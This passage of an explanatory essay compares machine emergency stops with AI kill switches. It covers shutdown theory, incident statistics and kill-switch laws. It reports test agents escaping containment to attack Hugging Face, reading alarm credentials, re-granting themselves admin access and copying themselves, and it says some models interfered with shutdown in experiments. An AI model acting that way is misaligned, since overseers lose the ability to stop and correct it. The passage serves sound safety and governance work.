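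Killing an agent immediately is much less of a problem when all its changes are in one database. Suppose the agent is moving $500 from one department's budget to another's. The program can group the two changes into a transaction, and if it is killed before the transaction completes, the database undoes both. The company's database and the bank share no such transaction, so the program has to check with the bank and correct its own records.

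A controlled stop can reverse some steps but can only finish or report others. The program can restore a database entry, but it can't take back an email that someone has read, and a bank may refuse to return a payment. When a step may be impossible to reverse, requiring approval before the agent acts is better than relying on a stop afterwards.

The faster harm is growing, the more of it occurs during a controlled stop. Knight lost about $170,000 a second on average, so a 30-second controlled stop would have cost about $5 million. Disconnecting immediately would have been better, even if it had left some records in disorder. The invoice agent does almost no harm in 30 seconds if the controlled stop first blocks all new tasks. Without that block, an agent that issues one command a second could carry out 30 more.

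Designers should decide beforehand which of an agent's commands are safe to interrupt, just as ISO 13850 requires them to decide beforehand how a machine will stop. Yue couldn't have been expected to work this out while running to her computer.

### What outlives the agent

Killing the agent's main program may leave other things running, just as cutting the power leaves a raised arm or a compressed spring:

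| What is left | What it may still do | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes, which are programs that the agent started | Continue deleting files or sending requests | End the whole container or group of processes |
| Scheduled tasks | Start a script the next morning | Search for tasks the agent created and remove them |
| Queued jobs and sent orders | Run on another company's computers | Cancel them with that company, if there is still time |
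| Credentials | Let a leftover program, or somebody else, use the agent's accounts | Revoke them and wait until the revocation takes effect |

Yue ended all the processes on her computer, which dealt with the first row. Ending only some of them might have left a deletion loop running.

The stop may not last, either. Many companies run programs under a supervisor, software that restarts any program that crashes. The supervisor may treat a killed agent as a crashed one and restart it within seconds, much as the protective stop at the bottling plant cleared itself. To latch the stop, someone has to configure the supervisor to keep the agent off until a person resets it.

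Revoking an agent's credentials may not end its access immediately. Online services often give a program an access token, a temporary pass with an expiry time. Some services check only that the token is genuine and in date, not whether the issuer has cancelled it, so the agent may keep its access until the token expires. With tokens that last an hour, this delay averages 30 minutes and can reach an hour.

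If access tokens expire after five minutes, the worst-case delay in cutting off an agent falls to five minutes. The agent then has to renew its token 12 times an hour. These renewals work like an authenticated heartbeat, since the agent loses its access without receiving any command if the issuer stops renewing. But if the issuer breaks down, every agent that depends on it stops within five minutes, including those in the middle of a payment.

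### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stopping them took several steps by two companies, and for most of that time neither company knew that it was dealing with the other's problem. The table combines the two companies' accounts, with times in UTC:

| Date | What happened |
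|---|---|
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigated an outage of an internal software server, noticed unusual activity and rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July | Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and removed the attacker's access, and it published a disclosure |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about other activity by agents in the same evaluation |
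| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more saved version from that family |

The first opportunity to stop the agents came during the outage. OpenAI's engineers closed the weakness they had found and had the rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours. Less than two days later, agents had found another way out. People had treated an attack mainly as a breakdown and restarted too soon, as had happened at the refinery that TRITON attacked.

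Hugging Face then stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-based monitoring system flagged the attack, and staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected computers and replaced credentials. They did not know whose model was behind the attack. They could remove the agents from their own systems but could not stop them at the source.

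Safeguards also hindered the investigators. They wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. A provider can't easily tell an investigator from an attacker, so companies should arrange access to a suitable model before an incident.

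OpenAI did not trace the attack until four days after the disclosure and nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's computers. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced. Somebody who sees a robot arm hit a colleague usually knows which robot to stop, but a company under attack over the internet may see only borrowed accounts and short-lived connections. The lesson about reach therefore carries over poorly to outsiders.

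At OpenAI, five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of an underlying server. An agent that gets such credentials before the alert is raised may be able to interfere with the alarm. The credentials for the stop and the alarm therefore need to be stored where the agent can't reach them, even after it has taken over its own server.

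Besides ending the evaluation, OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and block 311 storage areas that they had used to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents using a different model had found key material left over from the earlier attack and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Short-lived tokens don't prevent this, because whoever holds the signing key can make new ones until someone replaces the key.

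OpenAI has since changed its alert response so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If this rule had applied on 19 July, staff could have paused the activity around 12:35, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule also takes some pressure off the person on duty. Helander's model suggests that people demand stronger evidence before stopping when real dangers are rare, but under this rule staff stop by default and need evidence to carry on.

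OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations by type of task or agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. The automatic stop works like a train driver's vigilance alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company concluded this after it knew what to look for.

### Test modes and rehearsals

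OpenAI had run the evaluation without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. Later experiments showed that the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But using them in the evaluation might also have changed the result it was meant to measure.

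Robot programmers face a similar conflict. Their special mode replaces the closed gate with an enabling device and a low speed. For a hacking test, the replacement safeguard is stronger isolation. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, behind two independent layers of network controls. The comparison is limited because low speed makes a robot easier for the programmer to escape but may only delay an agent's escape.

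Everyday users also have reasons to remove safeguards. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds, its owner spends 25 minutes a day answering them. Many owners will probably turn the requests off or approve them without reading. They would have much less reason to do either if the agent asked only before payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

Emergency stops are easier to test on software agents than on physical machines. An engineer can copy an agent, give it fake accounts and stop it hundreds of times at different moments without endangering anyone. If 300 independent tests all succeed, the engineer can be 95% confident that the stop fails less than about 1% of the time under the tested conditions (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

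Stop tests have to resemble real use. Yue's instruction had worked on her test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction. The Airspeeder's crew made the same mistake by testing the kill switch at close range. Owners should repeat the tests when they change the model, because the old results may no longer apply. It would also be useful to check, a day after each test, whether the stopped agent still has any active processes, scheduled tasks or credentials.

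### How much to shut down

A company that can stop its agents still has to decide how many to stop, just as a factory has to decide how many machines each stop zone covers. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), who work with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, apply a similar idea to AI in *AI Kill Switches*. They describe levels at which someone can intervene, from the chips and buildings up to the software and network connections through which a system acts.

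An operator can intervene narrowly or broadly at each level. On the network, they can block one address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, they can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The organisation with technical control may be a cloud company or a network operator rather than the model's developer.

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the provider can block the account's access or the software that connects the model to its tools. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several organisations may have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest identifying the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that will halt it, who controls that action and how to verify that it worked. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not identify the source of their incident until 20 July 2026.

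A stop can only be as selective as the information used to target it. According to Perez, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This cut off people the order did not cover, including cyber-defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the method that had been shown to bypass its safeguards.

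Nobody had shown that the models were causing harm at the time, so the withdrawal differed from an emergency stop on a runaway agent. But the same difficulty would arise in an emergency. If a company can't tell which of 10,000 agents has the faulty instructions, it has to stop all of them or leave the faulty one running. Labelling each agent with its owner, model version and task makes a narrower stop possible. The European trading rules similarly require firms to know which algorithm sent an order. Collecting every user's nationality would also have allowed a narrower stop, but it would have intruded considerably on their privacy.

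### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and had two AI models from different companies classify each one independently. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. Nobody had stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%.

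Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 came from courts and 34 came from platforms or infrastructure providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, which most resemble a protective stop on a machine.

The 80% figure needs care because the database collects things that went wrong, so it contains few cases in which a stop worked. Many harms were also over before anyone could react. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the fatal crash in Tempe as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because he considers that harm already complete.

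For the incidents without a stop, Perez distinguishes between stops that were available but unused and stops that were possible but that nobody had set up. The second group was larger, with 632 incidents against 340. His figures also make it possible to work out the split by how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but absent |
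|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |

The overall pattern comes from the first row, which includes many deepfakes and other harmful content. When nothing stopped an agentic system, the most common reason was that nobody used a stop that already existed. This fits the escalator at Davis station and Knight's 45 minutes better than it fits the idea that a missing switch is the main problem. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked a stop, the missing part was technical, while for the other types it was mostly legal authority.

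These finer distinctions are less reliable than the headline figure. The two AI models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. They were also less consistent in judging how independently a system acted. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed their judgment on five.

His agentic group also includes self-driving cars and robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. Of the 30 cases in which the technology for a stop was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The study is therefore much more informative about AI-controlled machines than about agents like Yue's.

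## Where does the comparison with machines break down?

A software AI agent differs from a factory machine in three ways that affect how people can stop it. The model can take being stopped into account when it chooses what to do, many copies of the software can run at once in different places, and several organisations usually share control of it. Operators of robot fleets and railways have some experience with multiple copies and shared control, but much less with a machine that reasons about being stopped.

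### A machine does not reason about its stop button

A press may break in a way that disables its e-stop, but never in order to keep working. An AI agent could in principle work out that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task, and try to prevent the stop. Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and Semafor cites such resistance as a reason a legally required kill switch could be tricky to implement.

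People around machines have always been able to reason this way. Operators in the German surveys defeated safeguards that slowed their work, and the attackers at the Saudi refinery targeted its safety controllers. Safety engineers therefore have some experience with people who try to get around stops, but until now they have not had to deal with machines that do.

Theorists have tried to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its stop and how a designer could remove that reason. An early result concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside for a higher reward. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors, so the robot may learn to stay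 inside.

Suppose a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors and 10 for completing a trip outside, but a person interrupts half the trips, which then earn nothing. A program that averages its actual results values a trip at 5 points, so it stays inside. Q-learning, a common method, instead values a step by the best continuation open to the robot afterwards, whatever the person then makes it do, so it still values the trip at 10 points.

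Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. The proof assumes that interruptions are temporary and that the robot keeps trying every action often enough to learn its value. Sarsa, another common method, lacks this property, but they found a simple change that fixes it.

The guarantee is fairly narrow. A robot can't learn from a permanent shutdown, because it makes no further attempts. An agent with broad knowledge may infer that a shutdown would end its task, even if it has never been shut down. Correcting what it learns from interruptions would not remove the incentive this gives it to avoid shutdown.

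### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that is unsure what a person wants. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows whether the action would be bad and, if so, switches the robot off. If the robot's only goal is to benefit the person, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

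Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot thinks +10 has a probability of 60%. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes and the robot is confident:

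| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person is always right | Wait, if the person is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |

A robot that is 90% confident in its own judgment expects to do better by ignoring a person who is wrong one time in five. This might be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but that confidence may come from its designers' error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which a mistake in the robot's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

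This objection is serious because people most need an emergency stop when the designers have made a mistake. Carey suggests looking for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified module rather than on the whole model being right. Machine builders do something similar when they keep the safety relay separate from the machine's main controller.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with a shutdown button should shut down when someone presses it, not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise do its job competently. He proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

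Two of these conditions are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity means that its rankings are consistent with one another, so if it is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, it is also indifferent between A and C.

An example gives the central idea. An agent processes invoices, and its day can go in three ways:

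- Nobody presses the button, and it processes 100 invoices.
- Someone presses the button at noon, after it has processed 50.
- Someone presses the button at noon, after it has processed 40.

A useful agent prefers 50 invoices to 40. If it were indifferent between the full day and each of the two shortened days, transitivity would make it indifferent between 50 and 40 too. So in at least one case it must prefer a day with a press to a day without, or the reverse, and that can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Thornley also found a trade-off with patience, because the more an agent cares about later results, the more it will give up now to influence the button.

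Critics can reject the theorems' premises. Completeness is a convenient assumption in decision theory, and a language model may have no stable ranking of outcomes. Thornley himself uses the theorems to identify which condition designers should give up. He has proposed agents that have no preference between earlier and later shutdown but still prefer better work to worse when the shutdown time is the same. It is an open question whether this gap in their preferences would survive further training.

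None of these theories predicts how often a current agent would resist a stop, because nobody can determine its preferences in the way the theories require. But they are a good reason not to build a stop that depends on the model's cooperation.

### Withdrawing permissions from outside

A model can act only through ordinary programs and accounts, and someone outside can shut these off without relying on the model to stop itself. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable.

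This is a strong reply to worries about resistance. A model that understands its stop perfectly still can't change a database that rejects its password. However, the reply fails in several situations:

- The agent controls the permissions. If it holds the keys for issuing new credentials, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, it can restore the access that someone has just withdrawn.
- A copy is running on a computer that the people trying to stop it don't control or don't know about.
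- The people at the switch rely on the agent's own reports. The Off-Switch Game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, but an agent that hides a harmful action leaves the person with no reason to intervene.
- Something important depends on the agent. If it schedules ambulances, cutting it off may cost lives, and staff will understandably hesitate.
- The people who can stop it don't want to. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives work against using even a simple kill switch, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.

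Designers can do the most about the first of these problems, by storing the keys where the agent can't reach them. Records that the agent can't edit would also help people judge what it is doing. Neither measure helps with a copy of the agent on an unknown computer.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This is a heartbeat built into the hardware, so it could stop copies that nobody had found. But chips already in use would presumably lack this feature, and if the sender broke down, every chip that depended on it would stop within about a minute. Whoever controlled the sender would also have enormous power over other people's computing.

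### Software can run in many places at once

A robotaxi fleet also runs many copies of the same software. Cruise's recall covered 950 units, and at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan on the same evening. So the problems of one fault affecting many machines and one command stopping them all aren't new.

A robotaxi company knows how many vehicles it owns and can look for a missing one on the street. A robotaxi can't produce another robotaxi, but a software agent with access to enough computers can start more copies of itself in seconds. According to Perez, OpenAI's evaluation in July involved about 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

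Stopping nearly all copies of a software agent may not be enough, because the remaining ones could copy themselves, which robotaxis can't do. Suppose a company stops 99% of 1,200 agents, leaving 12. If each remaining agent starts one copy every ten minutes, and the copies do the same, there will be 1,536 after 70 minutes. The copying rate is invented, and computing power would eventually limit the growth.

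People may also overlook a copy of a software agent that is in storage and not running. They would probably notice a parked robot sooner because it takes up floor space.

In one respect, though, agents can be easier to stop than robots. Many copies of an agent send their requests to a single model on its developer's servers. If the developer blocks those requests, the copies can no longer plan, wherever their programs are running. A robotaxi carries its driving software on board and may keep going after it loses its connection.

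This advantage disappears when the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for download. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer can't stop all the copies from one place. Vermeer called doing any of this on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". He thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

### Several organisations share control

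The owner of a small factory can usually stop every machine in it. An agent may depend on four parties, each of which can stop a different part:

| Party | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's replies to an account | Scripts that the agent has already started |
| Cloud provider | The computer on which the agent runs | Copies on other providers' computers |
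| Deployer, the company that runs the agent | The agent's program and credentials | Orders it has already sent to other companies |
| User | A task, or access to the user's own accounts | The agent's work for other users |

The party that notices the harm may have the least power to end it. A user may see an agent sending abusive messages but be able to cancel only one task. The developer could cut off the model but may not notice the harm in thousands of ordinary-looking requests. Each party may also assume that another has already acted.

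Railways have long dealt with divided control. In Poland, one company manages the network and others run trains on it, but the radio-stop signal brakes every train in range, whichever company runs it. The law can require a shared mechanism like this. Perez notes that in 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

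Shared control doesn't by itself make a stop impossible. Railway companies agree on equipment and procedures before the trains run, and everyone knows who manages a given stretch of track. But an agent's owner can connect one company's model to another's server and a dozen online services in an afternoon, and those companies may not learn of each other until there is an emergency.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agentic system, plus emergency powers to order infrastructure providers to stop one. This would help when the developer or deployer can't be found or refuses to act. But a cloud provider that stops a whole server may also cut off customers unconnected to the incident, and someone other than the provider may control the least disruptive measure that Feldgoise and colleagues recommend.

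### Who may order a stop or a restart?

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully settled how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. The European law, the US bill and the Californian plans differ considerably on these points:

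| | EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | US AI Kill Switch Act | California's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | The person whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| On what evidence | No threshold | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency; no detailed test yet |
| Who may permit a restart | Not specified | Not specified | Not among the main announced proposals |
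| Status in early December 2026 | Law, but the duty is not due to apply until December 2027 at the earliest | Bill | Recommendations |

Article 14(4)(e) comes closest to an ordinary e-stop. It requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. That person can act on their own judgement. A separate article requires deployers to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

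High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, but an agent that tidies a private inbox would probably not count as one. Perez points out that the requirement is rarely detailed enough to establish what counts as a safe state. ISO 13850 leaves this question to the machine's designer, who knows what the machine will be doing. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its customers have connected to it.

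The EU originally planned to apply these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council have since backed delaying them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would instead give the power to the government. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

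Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control, so the government need not wait for deaths or large losses.

The definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so a company in the same position could argue that the Secretary had no power to intervene. It is more sensible to argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but it would be better if the bill settled this in advance.

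A government order would also be too slow for some incidents. Knight Capital's losses grew by about $10 million a minute, so they would have reached the $100 million threshold in roughly ten minutes, and consulting two other senior officials might take longer. The power is more useful against an incident that lasts for days, while fast ones need the automatic limits that Knight lacked.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, much as an emergency stop on a machine stays latched until someone resets it. This protects the public if the company is wrong about the danger. If the government is wrong, a harmless system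 could be off for a week before the Secretary has to respond, and the request is treated as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond.

The bill doesn't say when an order ends or who must check the system before it runs again. U.S. House records show that Rep. Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November Lieu still wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in early January.

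California's AI executive order of 18 September 2026 asked two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including how to require a kill switch (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order itself did not give anybody the power to stop an AI system. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a kill switch requirement two years earlier.

In September, the proposals under consideration included requiring companies to develop an emergency shut-off, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). By 18 November, the recommendations also included giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

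State officials would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The power would therefore be a backup, as an e-stop should be. Companies would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

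A law on restarting would probably be as useful as one on stopping. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a server that staff had rebuilt and put back into service within hours. A rule like ABB's for robots would require someone to find out why the stop was necessary before releasing the stop. For a powerful AI system, that check should involve someone other than the company that loses money while the system is off.

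The staged return of Anthropic's models after the US government's order in June 2026 was a step in this direction. But Perez notes that the government never published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding. So outsiders couldn't judge whether the evidence justified the stop, or whether Anthropic's new filter justified the restart.
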